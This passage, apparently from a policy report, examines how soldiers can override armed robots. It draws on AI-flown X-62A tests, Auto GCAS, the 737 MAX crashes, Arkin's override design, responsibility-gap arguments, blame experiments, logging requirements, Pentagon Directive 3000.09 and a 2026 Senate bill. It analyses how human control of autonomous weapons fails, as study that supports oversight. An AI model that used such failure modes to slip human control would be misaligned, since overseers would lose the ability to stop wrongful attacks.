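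Newer experiments mostly show the same overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI. Its October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = -0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. An army that copied the usual design would learn whether the software helps its soldiers, but it would also have to test the software alone to learn whether human control improves the results.

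The two reviews differ on whether explanations from the AI help. In the 2024 review, they made no significant difference. In the 2026 review, people gained more from AI that explained itself, and combinations in which people and AI handled separate parts of a task also did better. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, because experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. Results varied so much between experiments that neither review's average is a good forecast for any particular robot.

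*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should pay more attention to whether people learn during such experiments. It also notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments is known to work well. The squad could use this method by having the operator classify the object before seeing the software's answer and letting the robot fire only if the two agree.

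### The X-62A and its safety pilots

The closest thing to a military test of the proposal used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. In September 2023, AI agents flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with the aircraft as close as 2,000 feet apart. Pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they never had to use it during any of the 21 flights in the series, which began in December 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* also reports no takeovers, but places all 21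 flights before the dogfights.

Twenty-one flights without a takeover are only limited evidence that takeovers are rarely needed. If each flight had a 13% chance of needing one, a run of 21 without any would still happen about 5% of the time. The software also changed during the testing, as the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical code. And if the pilots never intervened, the flights can't show how well they would have done it.

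The aircraft also had an automatic safeguard. The Air Current describes "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft gets close to one, the trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. So the statement that pilots never had to take over may mean only that they never chose to, and none of the three accounts gives the number of times a trip handed them control. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things still seem to be going wrong before they slowly improve. A less experienced pilot might grab the controls at that moment and spoil a working recovery.

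Test teams also design their tests so that a takeover will succeed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out precautions for flying an aircraft with a neural network near another aircraft. The team flies only in clear weather and between fixed altitudes, after simulating every scenario. It also leaves enough room for a safety pilot to recover the aircraft, whereas the squad's operator at the road junction has no such room.

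The pilots' most useful corrections may have come between flights. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, says pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule for how fast to approach at each distance, and engineers built it into the training. Such a correction takes days, but it applies to every later flight and doesn't require anybody to react in time. Soldiers who test the squad's robots should have a similar way to report bad behaviour that they didn't need to override or had no chance to.

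The Air Force has since given the software more to do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed jet in eight flights, in tests that ended in April 2026. The AI locked on to the target itself, which people had done in the dogfights. In July, DARPA (2026) announced flights of ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets the pilot change between human and AI control with one switch. Neither account gives figures for how often a human took over. It would be a pity if the Air Force weren't counting takeovers, since these aircraft could supply the figures that armies lack.

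### When the machine overrides the pilot

On ordinary F-16s, a computer can override the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a 5-G climb and then returns control to the pilot.

In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 G. His jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, could only call "Two recover" over the radio again and again, which had no effect because the student was unconscious. The jet's software pulled it up with less than four seconds left before impact.

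*Auto GCAS*, a page by co-developer Lockheed Martin, credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. No one has evidence nearly as good that human overrides of armed robots reduce errors.

The designers of an Air Force collision avoidance system ranked three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions could sensibly come last because pilots can switch the system off if they don't trust it. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to win their trust. To set the threshold, pilots flew towards terrain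 and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The software had to act after that point, but while the aircraft could still clear the ground. The designers called this window the "nuisance budget".

In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a system for light aircraft. It prevented a crash in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated situations. They then checked it against more than 8,000 real flights and found that it would have stepped in needlessly in over 30% of them, especially around airports, where pilots fly towards the ground on purpose. A test that measured only crash prevention would have missed this problem.

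Auto GCAS is a case for letting software overrule people when the question is narrow, because hitting the ground is always bad and the software can calculate when it will happen. A robot can't use a map to work out which people are civilians. But software could still keep its gun from pointing at the squad's own soldiers, and a test on the X-62A jet suggests that such limits can hold even against a determined pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that software blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the jet within limits. The software completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break those limits.

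Armies should probably not copy the ranking, though. An unnecessary 5-G pull-up can ruin a mission or endanger a pilot, whereas an unnecessary stop at the junction usually does less harm than killing a civilian. A stop command near civilians should therefore prioritize preventing harm over avoiding interference. The pilots' reaction is still a warning that soldiers will find a way to disable anything that keeps stopping their robots for no reason.

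### How 737 MAX pilots lost control with an override in reach

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and pushed the airliner's nose down when that sensor indicated it was pointing too steeply upwards. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On October 29, 2018, false readings from the sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on the control column, but it kept restarting, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

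Pilots could stop MCAS for good with two cutoff switches between the seats. On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them. The switches also cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail, so the crew had to turn a wheel by hand. At that speed, the force of the air made the wheel too hard to move. They apparently switched the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

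The override did work once, on the day before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault used the cutoff switches and landed safely. The override would have passed an acceptance test based on that flight, but the crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, who could think while the other two flew.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without reproducing the sensor failure behind it, so Boeing's pilots never faced the shaking control column and conflicting speed warnings that the real crews had to deal with at the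 same time.

For the squad's robots, this means testing an override together with the fault that would make it necessary. If a damaged camera makes the junction robot misidentify other objects as launchers throughout its view, the operator has to judge the attack using images from the same damaged camera. The testers should also let the fault continue after the first override, because an operator who can cancel one wrong attack may not be able to cancel ten quickly enough.

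### What a test programme should measure

The army in the example needs to run every scenario with the robot alone, with a soldier alone, and with both. The gun can fire blanks, and the robot can record what it would have done if the soldier hadn't taken over. The testers know who is carrying a stretcher, so they can tell good overrides from bad ones. In combat, often nobody finds out whether the person the soldier spared was an enemy.

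| Measure | How to test it | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | Count the wrongful attacks that the operator lets through | The operator catches many errors when they are common but few when they are rare |
| Wrong overrides | Count the correct attacks that the operator cancels, and the wrong people they shoot | The rate is above the break-even for the army's chosen weights |
| Handover failures | Record who controls the gun at every moment, including when the operator gives control back | The gun fires when both the operator and the software have let go, or when both are steering |
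| Fatigue | Repeat the trial in the first hour of a watch and after a night without sleep | The average is good, but the last hour is terrible |
| Jamming | Break and delay the link while the operator is busy with another robot | The operator's screen shows that the gun is locked, but it isn't |

A trial of 1,000 decisions is too small to show whether overrides reduce errors. If the operator corrects 12 of 20 errors, the true share could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If the operator wrongly overrides 10 of the 980 correct decisions, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.6% to 1.9%, with the break-even rate of 1.2% in the middle of that range. The testers would need about 8,000 correct decisions to tell a rate of 1% from one of 1.2% with reasonable confidence.

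Testers could save time by planting more errors, so that the robot is wrong in half the trials. But soldiers would soon learn to distrust it and would catch far more errors than on a real watch, where hours may pass without one. A sensible compromise is to plant many errors when comparing displays and controllers, and then to run long, dull trials with rare errors before accepting the robot.

The testers should check both kinds of error whenever they change something. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) recommend giving important alerts a unique look and sound, and showing current data alongside past values. Both seem useful for the squad's screen. But suppose a more alarming sound raises the corrections from 12 to 15 and the wrong overrides from 1% to 2%. The total then rises from about 18 errors to about 25, because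 the sound has made the operator more nervous but no better at recognising stretchers. The army might still want the sound when there are civilians at the junction, for the reasons given above, but it should know that the sound increases the total number of errors.

### Signs that an override exists only on paper

A robot with a working stop button can pass inspection and still behave, in practice, as if nobody were supervising it. Patriot missile crews in 2003 also had the power to stop the attacks on friendly aircraft. Records from a trial or a month in service can reveal this problem.

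The clearest sign that overrides are not helping is an operator who cancels wrong and correct decisions at the same rate. If 20 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, an operator who canceled 5% of each kind would fix one error and add 49 new ones. Approval times are nearly as informative. An operator who typically needs five seconds to understand a scene but approves most attacks in under two is trusting the software's label. An operator who never overrides anything is harder to interpret, since the robot may have been right every time. The army should therefore occasionally add a recorded wrongful attack to the operator's queue, with the real gun locked, and see whether the operator catches it.

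Other signs concern the unit more than the operator. Nobody may have practised a takeover since training, the only soldier who knows the PIN may be asleep, or soldiers may have taped over the alarm. The log may contain many stop commands from quiet days but none from attacks, when the operator had no time to send them. An army that finds any of these problems should change how the robot works until it has fixed them. It could keep the gun locked until a person approves each attack. If that person approves everything in two seconds, the lock won't help, and the robot shouldn't be armed at that junction.

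## Deciding who may take over and who answers for the result

An army that has tested its overrides still has to decide which soldiers may use them and who is responsible when a robot kills the wrong people. These decisions affect each other, because anyone allowed to take over can expect investigators to ask why they didn't.

### Who may use each override

If any nearby soldier could take over a robot, the squad could still control its robots if the operator died, and a soldier standing beside a malfunctioning gun could act at once. But nine people could then fire four machine guns remotely, most of them with little practice. Letting only the operator take over avoids this but makes the squad depend on one person staying awake and alive. The squad leader knows the plan and already answers for the squad, but is the busiest person in a firefight and may have no screen.

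The army doesn't have to give every override to the same people. For the squad, a sensible division might be:

| Action | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Stop a robot | Anyone in the squad |
| Veto an attack | Operator, deputy operator or squad leader |
| Drive a robot, aim and fire | Operator or deputy operator |
| Unlock a gun after someone has stopped the robot | Operator, with the squad leader's agreement |
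| Choose whether a robot waits for approval | Squad leader |

The drawback is that one frightened soldier can stop the robot guarding the junction. The army can probably accept that, as long as whoever stops a robot has to tell the squad leader immediately.

The manufacturer's technician shouldn't be able to fire the robots, even if he or she understands them better than anyone in the squad. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) calls for the software to verify that only military personnel are in charge, because civilians have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.

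### Conflicting commands and a dead operator

While Air France Flight 447 was stalling in 2009, one pilot pushed his control stick forward and the other pulled his back. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reports that neither knew what the other was doing, because the sticks gave no physical sign. Two soldiers with gamepads could also give a robot conflicting commands. The robot should therefore obey one driver at a time and show that driver's name on every screen. If a second soldier asks for control and the driver doesn't answer within a few seconds, the robot should lock its gun and pass control to the second soldier.

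People may also disagree about whether the robot should fire. Suppose the operator sees a stretcher on the screen, while the squad leader, at a window, sees what looks like a muzzle flash and orders the robot to fire. The squad leader outranks the operator but may not have the better view. A simple rule is that when they disagree, the robot holds fire until the two have spoken. If the object is a launcher, those few seconds of delay could get someone in the squad killed, but if the order to fire prevailed, one mistaken person could overrule another who can see the stretcher.

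If the operator dies while driving one robot, they let go of the switch that they have to hold down, and that robot stops. The other three carry on without a supervisor, so each robot should lock its gun if the operator doesn't answer a regular prompt. The deputy can then bring the robots back one at a time. It would be better to train a deputy who is usually elsewhere than to use the guard on the cellar steps, because a grenade that kills the operator could easily kill the guard too.

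### Taking over to commit a crime

Suppose three enemy soldiers walk towards the footbridge with their hands up. The robot's software recognises a surrender and doesn't propose an attack. The operator, who lost a friend an hour ago, overrides this working safeguard by taking manual control and shoots the soldiers. A soldier with a rifle could commit the same crime, but the operator can do it from a cellar and blame the software afterwards.

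Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed a system with this danger in mind. His robot follows prohibitions from the law of war, which forbid certain attacks, and obligations from the mission's rules of engagement, which require it to attack certain targets. The robot may fire only if an obligation applies and no prohibition does.

A program called the responsibility advisor makes people accept responsibility explicitly. Before a mission, the operator enters their name, military ID and date of last training. They confirm each obligation separately, review any prohibitions that have changed since their training, and type their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

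If an operator wants the robot to break a prohibition, the program displays each rule that the attack would violate, with an explanation, and the operator must acknowledge every one. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must confirm with a separate code. The program then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. After the override, Arkin and colleagues regard the robot as an extension of the soldier, and the people who overrode it accept all responsibility for what it does.

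One person can stop the robot without first explaining why. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that this override is like a big red button.

One detail of the design is dangerous, however. The override reverses whatever the software has decided:

| Software's decision | Override off | Override on |
|---|---|---|
| Don't fire | Gun can't fire | Gun can fire |
| Fire | Gun can fire | Gun can't fire |

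Suppose the operator turns the override on to protect the stretcher party. A second later the robot gets a better view, and its software changes its decision to "don't fire". If the override is still on, the gun can now fire. The two-person check might prevent this, but only if the program runs it again when the software changes its decision. An army should use separate controls for stopping and permitting an attack.

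The second code also does little to prevent a crime if the superior wants it too. Arkin and colleagues tried the program on a scenario based on video from an Apache helicopter, in which the pilot shot three insurgents and was then told to kill the wounded one. Anyone who gives such an instruction would presumably also enter the second code. The message to the lawyers is a better deterrent if neither person can block it.

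The evidence for the design is thin. An experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios, and the program displayed the correct rules. Arkin and colleagues left it to later experiments to test whether people who use the program obey the law more often.

They also suggest it may be wise to leave out the override that permits forbidden attacks, so that the robot can err only by not firing. This is hard to reconcile with full manual control, which lets the operator aim at anyone. As a compromise, they recommend a double trigger pull, in which the program warns the operator of any violation and the gun fires only if the operator confirms. This wouldn't save the prisoners, but it would make it harder for the operator at the footbridge to claim a mistake.

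### Whether an override closes the responsibility gap

The operator at the footbridge is plainly guilty, but it is harder to say who is responsible when the software chooses the target. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Normally, a manufacturer transfers control to the operator through a manual that specifies how the machine will behave, but a machine that keeps learning while it works may stop behaving that way. In one of his examples, a self-adjusting lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which neither the manufacturer nor anyone in the building could have predicted.

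The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war in an article that is also called *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and considers who might be to blame:

- The **programmers** may have warned the army about the machine's limits, or may have been unable to predict what it would learn.
- The **commander** ordered the mission, but didn't control a machine that chose its own targets.
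- The **machine** can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but aren't mature enough to be responsible themselves. He thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so using these machines would be wrong. In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, Robillard (2025) still ranks this among the most popular arguments against autonomous weapons.

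The argument is weaker for machines like the squad's robots. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day resembled artillery, where the officer who orders the fire is responsible for shells that miss. If trials show that a robot wrongly attacks people in 20 of every 1,000 decisions, a commander who deploys it knows roughly what risk they are taking with other people's lives, and can fairly be held responsible for taking it even though they didn't choose the particular victims. But the commander no longer knows the risk if the software changes after the trials, so an army that wants clear responsibility shouldn't let its robots learn in the field.

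One of Matthias's own examples counts against the view, held by some supporters of manual control, that it closes any remaining responsibility gap because a person could always have intervened. A technician on Earth steers a Mars rover by remote control. A sandstorm hides the ground, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody would hold the technician responsible for the loss, even though they had manual control the whole time.

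The squad's operator may be in a similar position. With the illustrative numbers for jamming and busy operators, a takeover would stop only about 27% of the robots' mistaken attacks. In the rest, the operator would have the right to intervene but couldn't do it in time.

Sparrow also objects that blame can be unclear even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may decide to attack because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile on the display. If the mark is wrong, it isn't obvious that the pilot is to blame. The same is true of the squad's operator if the screen wrongly displays "launcher".

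An override settles who is responsible in some cases. An operator who takes control and shoots is responsible because they chose the target. An operator who clearly sees a stretcher, has time to stop the robot and does nothing is also to blame. In other cases, the override mainly gives investigators one more person to suspect.

### How the nearest person gets the blame

Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the machine's reputation.

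Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level. The operators relied on readings from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found deeper problems in how the plant was run, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

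In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and it disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever it was running. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, since police found that she had probably been streaming a television show. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, and had disabled emergency braking that might have compensated.

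Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians couldn't tell that anything had gone wrong, and the press blamed the computer. Elish also points out that the public heard about the accidents only months later, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

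This comparison is a problem for supporters of manual control. If a robot had no override, people would probably blame those who built it or sent it out, as they did with the Therac-25. Adding an override that usually comes too late would do little to protect the stretcher party, but it would give people a reason to blame the operator instead.

Contracts can make this worse. Elish describes how regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a contract requires only ten seconds' warning, a manufacturer whose robot gives ten seconds has met its obligation, and any later failure looks like the operator's fault. The army should instead hold the manufacturer to a minimum rate of successful takeovers in realistic trials.

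### Whether being able to take over creates a duty

Someone who knows a death is about to happen and can easily prevent it has a moral duty to do so. The squad's operator has a stronger duty, because watching the robots is their job. But if the army lets all nine soldiers stop a robot, it shouldn't expect all nine to watch for mistakes, since each might assume somebody else is watching. Anyone in the squad should be allowed to stop a robot, but one named person at a time should have the duty to supervise it.

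The law usually punishes people for failing to act only if they had a duty to act. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires soldiers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. An operator who sees that the robot is targeting a stretcher and has time to stop it must therefore do so, while one who reasonably mistakes the stretcher for a launcher hasn't broken this rule. International courts also rarely convict people of war crimes for carelessness alone, so an operator who missed the stretcher because they were watching a film would be more likely to face a charge of neglecting their duty under their own country's military law.

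Commanders have a wider duty under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. They are responsible for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adapts this test to machines by basing it on whether the commander knew or should have known what kinds of acts the system would carry out. A court might not accept this adaptation, because Article 28 concerns crimes that people commit, and a robot has no criminal intent.

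*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argued that commanders and operators would usually escape criminal liability unless they intended to use a fully autonomous weapon to commit a crime. Commanders might not be able to foresee an unlawful attack or stop it in time, and they couldn't punish a robot afterwards. Victims would also struggle to sue, since American law often protects the military and its contractors.

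People who think existing law is adequate reply that a commander can be liable for their own decisions, such as sending a robot that can't recognise stretchers to a junction that civilians use. Overcash (2024) argues that human control makes these weapons tools rather than agents, so the law can assign accountability to people. Overcash also distinguishes the operator who launches a weapon from the commander who orders its use, because an investigation may reach different conclusions about each. States are responsible for what their armed forces do even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

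Human Rights Watch seems right about criminal law in the hardest cases, where nobody intended or foresaw the attack. State responsibility can still get the victims' families compensation, but it doesn't punish anyone, and families may find it hard to make a foreign government pay. A soldier's right to take over changes little in these cases, because prosecutors would still have to prove what that soldier knew and could have done.

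Developers are easy to overlook because they are far away when the robot fires. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, says in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that developers are responsible for the actions of the AI systems they create. She adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. For the squad's robots, developers choose what counts as a launcher and what confidence level the software must reach before it announces an attack.

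The same article describes a missile attack on a school in Iran that killed 175 people, most of them girls. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, argues that outdated information led the Pentagon's Maven software to mark the school as a target. The site was no longer part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Baker blames the people who failed to update the database and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. A person with a veto might have had no reason to suspect that the entry was years old.

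### How people divide blame in experiments

Public opinion doesn't determine who is guilty, but it can affect whom an army investigates and how hard. Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, asked 282 people to read about a raid in which an officer orders an operator to deploy a humanoid robot. In unclear circumstances, the robot fires its machine gun and fatally wounds a girl. Half the participants read about a robot with better sensors, better navigation and less human oversight. Participants rated blame from 1 to 7:

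| Who is to blame | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |

People blamed the more sophisticated robot more, but the blame they placed on the two humans differed only slightly, and not significantly.

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, got a somewhat different result with Sparrow's story about the surrendering soldiers. They told 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany that either a human pilot or an AI had dropped the bomb. Participants held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.89 standard deviations, and held the general who sent the aircraft more responsible when an AI flew it, by 0.65 standard deviations. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot (human or AI) and the general was about the same in both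 versions.

Operators may get less blame when they have less control. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments with Americans about drone attacks that mistakenly killed civilians. Participants blamed the drone's operator less when the drone was more autonomous. Dawtry and Callan found no such drop, possibly because an operator deployed the robot in both versions of their story.

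None of these results isolates the effect of an override. The closest test comes from civilian cars. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described fatal accidents in which a main driver was in control and a second driver could take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one comparison, the machine's average blame was about 76 out of 100 when it drove alone, 60 when it drove with a human backup, and 49 when it was the backup for a human. When the backup driver wrongly took over, people blamed humans and machines about equally.

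If people judge robot soldiers as they judge cars, a manufacturer could therefore reduce the blame on its robot by 16 points just by adding a person who might have intervened. That fits Elish's theory well, but it doesn't prove that the lower blame is unfair, because a backup driver sometimes could have prevented the accident.

Superiors can also benefit from delegating to machines. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Hiding Behind Machines*. According to Kneer and Christen's summary, people who delegate a task to a machine avoid punishment more easily than those who delegate it to another person. An army should therefore be wary of a commander who prefers robots for the attacks most likely to go wrong.

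In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, an experiment with 2,647 people, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues found that effort to prevent an accident was crucial to how people assigned blame. An operator who tried to take over a robot and failed might therefore be blamed less than one who did nothing, but only if investigators can tell that the operator tried.

### What a log must record

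After the stretcher party dies, everyone knows the object in the grainy picture was a stretcher, and it may look obvious. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper about blame for robots' errors, describes the research on this hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Investigators should therefore watch what the operator saw, at the same speed and with the same delay, before anyone tells them what the object was.

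To make that possible, the log needs to cover:

- **The decision to deploy:** who sent the robot, who chose its settings, and what they knew about its error rate.
- **The software:** the version, how it classified the people, how certain it was, and which rules were active. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, give each rule a written description and a marker for whether it is active, so an investigator wouldn't have to read computer code.
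- **The operator's screen:** the exact picture and warnings, when they appeared, and which robot the operator was looking at.
- **The commands:** who was logged in, what they pressed, and when the robot received and obeyed it.

The robot and the operator's console should each keep a copy of the log, because a jammed link may stop either from receiving the other's records. Their clocks have to agree to within a fraction of a second, since otherwise a command that arrives half a second too late can look as though it came in time. Nobody in the unit should be able to edit or delete the files. Recording the screen uses storage, and an enemy who captures a robot could learn a lot from an unencrypted log, but both problems are manageable.

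Even a perfect log can't show what the operator noticed or believed. It also identifies a login rather than a person, so it is little help in establishing who took over if soldiers share a PIN.

### A failed takeover at the junction

One night the squad leader, who is short of soldiers, sets the junction robot to fire unless the operator intervenes. Two people appear with a patient on a stretcher while the operator is driving the field robot. Interference interrupts the link just as the junction robot sends its ten-second warning. The robot kills all three people, and the logs contain this sequence:

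| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot identifies a launcher and sends its warning |
| 3 | The link recovers, and the warning appears on the operator's screen |
| 5 | The operator switches to the junction robot's picture |
| 9 | The operator presses the button for manual control |
| 10 | The robot fires |
| 11 | The operator gets control |

The operator had only seven seconds to take control and took eight, which is faster than the typical ten. An investigator who looked only at the contract might instead conclude that the robot gave ten seconds' warning and the operator reacted too late. Under the earlier assumptions about reaction times, an operator has about a 19% chance of taking manual control within seven seconds. With an immediate stop command, the chance would have been about 98%.

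Whether the operator is at fault therefore depends largely on how the army trained its soldiers. If it taught them to press stop first and look afterwards, failing to do so was a serious mistake, though hardly a crime. If it taught them to take control and look around, the operator quickly did what they had learned.

The squad leader has more to explain because they let a robot fire without approval at a junction that civilians use. Their share of the blame depends on whether anyone had told them that the software confuses stretchers with launchers. If the developers knew and kept quiet, they bear much of the responsibility. If they told the army and the warning never reached the squad, investigators should look for the officer who failed to pass it on.

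Locking the gun after one second without contact, or when the operator selected the robot at five seconds, would have saved the stretcher party despite the software's mistake. Whoever approved the robot without either safeguard should answer for that decision, and the army should add both before it disciplines the operator. The state should compensate the families without waiting for investigators to agree on who was to blame.

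## Checking the design against law and military policy

Neither the law of armed conflict nor current Pentagon policy requires that soldiers be able to take manual control of an armed robot. Official texts usually call for human judgment or a way to switch the weapon off. Two American proposals from June 2026 mention manual control, but mainly as a fallback for when the robot's software fails or an enemy interferes with it. An army that wants its soldiers to be able to take over at any time will have to write most of that requirement itself.

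### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, from January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

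The vagueness is partly deliberate. American diplomats argued in a 2018 paper for talks in Geneva that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon. They gave the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises little judgment, approving each recommended strike by reflex. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, explains in its guide to the policy that people can exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

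An army could therefore satisfy the directive with four robots that nobody can drive. Violations are harder to identify, because testers can't check for an "appropriate" level of judgment until somebody decides what that level is.

The directive is more specific about stopping a weapon. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

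Together, these rules in effect require a stop command, but they don't set a time limit for it. A switch on the robot's back might count as a clear procedure, even though an operator in a cellar 500 metres away couldn't use it.

The directive sets a higher standard for operator-supervised weapons, whose design must let operators end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even when the weapon has failed. With a five-second warning, the squad's junction robot would be unlikely to qualify, because operators would usually veto an attack too late. It might qualify if the army trained them to stop the robot first and look afterwards.

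Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group must approve them again before soldiers receive them. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other objects are exempt from this review, but the exemption doesn't cover a robot that fires at people unless its operator intervenes. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to Congress, including the reason for each and how long it should last.

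### Senator Kelly's bill

Several senators proposed bills in June 2026 to set firmer rules. The bills followed a public dispute between the government and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on June 4. It would make the secretary of defense ensure, "to the maximum extent practicable", that an autonomous weapon:

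- lets operators supervise it during a mission;
- gives commanders or operators a way to intervene in its use of force or end it;
- has "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when its autonomous systems have degraded, or when an enemy is jamming them, spoofing them with false signals or attacking them in some other way.

Each of these three requirements has a second qualification, "when appropriate given system design". There is a reasonable case for some flexibility, because nobody can steer an interceptor missile by hand in its last second of flight, and a strict rule might ban weapons that protect ships' crews. Kelly's bill has a separate clause to protect weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

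But the second qualification lets a manufacturer weaken the rule through its own design choices. A company could leave out driving controls to save money, then argue that manual control isn't appropriate for a robot designed without them. Officials might reject that argument, but a contract can prevent it by listing which robots need manual control and any exceptions.

The first qualification applies to every design requirement, including one that the weapon operate consistently with the law of armed conflict. Read literally, Kelly's bill therefore requires lawful operation only as far as practicable. This is probably careless drafting, since the law binds the armed forces anyway.

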